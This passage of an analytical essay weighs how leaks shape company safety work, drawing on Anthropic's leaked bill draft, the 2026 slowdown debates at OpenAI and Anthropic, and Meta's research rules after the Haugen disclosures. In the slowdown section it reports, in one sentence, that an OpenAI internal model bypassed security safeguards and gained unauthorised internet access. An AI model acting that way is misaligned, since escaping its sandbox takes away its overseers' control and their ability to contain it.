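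The case is useful because the disclosure was so small. Three researchers saw the document, and nobody had given it to a newspaper. Suppose the employee who wrote the two-week memo wants to know whether two weeks is long enough to investigate an odd test result. The best person to ask may work at a university or an evaluation company. A general question will get a general answer, but if the employee sends the memo, they could be fired over a sentence about the release schedule. They can't be sure beforehand which sentence the company will object to.

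This uncertainty affects early drafts most. Lawyers have already reviewed a finished policy and can approve it for outside comment, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. A rough draft has no such approval, although outside advice could improve it most easily. A company could reduce the problem without publishing anything by keeping a list of outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements and giving staff a quick way to clear a document before they send it. The disputed firings of 2026, in which Tomek Korbak said his offence was how he communicated with METR, suggest that even an approved outside contact may not be enough if the limits are unclear.

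### The slowdown discussions of 2026

The draft measures in the slowdown debate are harder to identify, because outsiders have mostly heard about conversations. Staff set out their concerns in a letter in July 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to staff about a possible slowdown in September. That month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On November 24 Axios published Mills's report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model.

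The news report on its staff's fears could have caused Anthropic to slow down only if the company made that decision after the report came out, or because it knew the report was coming.

The public record does not establish when Anthropic decided to delay training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage until at least January, but gave no date for the decision. Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive, and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. His explanation distinguishes Anthropic's delay from OpenAI's in September, but leaves open whether press coverage played a part.

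Some evidence suggests that the decision came first. Amodei's announcement was the second part of an essay on pacing AI development, and the first part was already public when Cimino cited it in October. The second part came with a list of legislative priorities and the trial of a 14-day wait. A company could settle all of that in six days that included Thanksgiving, but it would have to work quickly. On the other hand, a chief executive can postpone a training run with one instruction, and much of the essay could have been ready before anyone agreed to the delay.

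The decision and the announcement may also have had different causes. Anthropic could have decided in early November to wait, planned to say nothing until January, and then spoken up because the Axios report had made silence look bad. In that case the leak would have changed what the public knew but not the training schedule. A third possibility is that the same worries led to both the leak and the delay. If many employees were frightened by what the models could do, some would tell reporters and others would tell Amodei, and the delay would have followed whether or not Axios published anything. I find this explanation the most natural, though there is no more direct evidence for it than for the others.

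A dated training schedule or a record of the meeting where Anthropic's leaders chose to wait would establish the order of events but not the cause, because companies often learn about a large news story before it appears, when reporters ask them for comment.

Whatever the order of events, public knowledge of the debate did not stop Anthropic from going ahead with a cautious measure, even though both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But these are only the ideas that leaders were willing to endorse publicly, and they stop well short of ending training, which some of the people in Mills's report had raised.

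### Meta's research after Haugen

A leak can help the draft it exposes but harm later ones. The longest record comes from Meta, where a very large leak happened in 2021 and people have since described what changed.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the financial regulator. The best-known pages were research slides, including one that said Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The first stories appeared in mid-September 2021, and before the end of the month Instagram had paused work on a version of the app for children. Outsiders had been demanding this precaution for months, and it became easy to adopt after the disclosures.

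In a public post that October, Mark Zuckerberg warned that if people attack organisations for studying their own effects on the world, companies will learn that it is safer not to study them. He had an interest in saying so, since the research embarrassed him, but the incentive he described is real, because a company that never asks teenagers how Instagram makes them feel has no findings to leak.

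The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Meta was also making some staff discussion groups on safety and elections private to limit leaks. Until then, employees across the company had been able to read many of these groups. With a group closed, an engineer on another team could no longer come across a safety proposal there and offer to help.

The more serious allegations came in September 2025, when the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, politics, race and harassment about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. Meta allegedly suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, and describe findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal".

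One of the group, Jason Sattizahn, had studied virtual reality at Meta. He said a boss ordered him to delete a recording of a teenager saying that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, on Meta's virtual reality service. Sattizahn and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the allegations rested on a few examples combined to fit a false story. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety and wellbeing. Meta added that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, which could explain the order to delete a recording.

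The 180 approvals show that research continued, but the figure doesn't reveal how many studies researchers proposed, how many they decided not to propose, or what the lawyers removed from those that went ahead. Meta approved nearly all the proposals if there were 190, but fewer than half if there were 400. The count also can't resolve a complaint about vague wording, because a study whose main finding was made vague is still counted.

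The employees' evidence has gaps too. They were in dispute with the company and chose which documents to give to Congress. Given the timing, the leak probably contributed to the new rules, but Meta was also facing investigations and lawsuits in which internal research could be used against it. Lawyers might have recommended the same changes for that reason alone. Involving lawyers protects documents better against a court order than against a leaker, who can copy a privileged document as easily as any other.

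A filing by American school districts that are suing Meta describes a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts claim that Meta then ended the work, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. If the districts are right, some of the caution about research that people blame on Haugen's disclosures predates the leak.

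### Drafting for the day it leaks

Anthropic may have drawn a similar lesson from its much smaller leak. The first mistake Amodei admitted was that his team had made the text look like a complete bill, which caused trouble when it got out. To avoid repeating this, the team could publish its next bill early, as Amodei said he would probably do with a serious one. It could also send congressional offices a few disconnected paragraphs or explain its ideas by phone, which would be harder to misread if leaked but also harder for anyone to check.

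The reaction to Amodei's post might push Anthropic towards discussing legislation by phone. His account of his private work on legislation drew nearly 1.9 million views, and many people replied to ask why the head of a private company was designing American law, or to accuse him of trying to hurt developers of open models. The post gave people who had wanted Anthropic to be more open about its lobbying what they had asked for, but other people criticized the company for it.

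A leak that leads a company to adopt a safeguard could still do harm overall. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 20 safety studies a year and one in ten leads to a new safeguard, so it adopts two a year. A leak then forces it to adopt one extra safeguard at once, but also makes it drop a fifth of its studies each year. If the dropped studies were as useful as the rest, the company loses 0.4 of a safeguard a year, and the total loss exceeds the gain after two and a half years.

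The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If a company drops its most sensitive studies first, it probably loses the ones most likely to have led to a safeguard, so the loss could exceed the gain within a year. If the leak also leads to a law that makes such studies compulsory, there may be no loss. Nobody has measured these quantities at Meta or at any AI company. The closest substitute would be a list of the studies that Meta's researchers proposed in the years before and after September 2021, including those Meta rejected.
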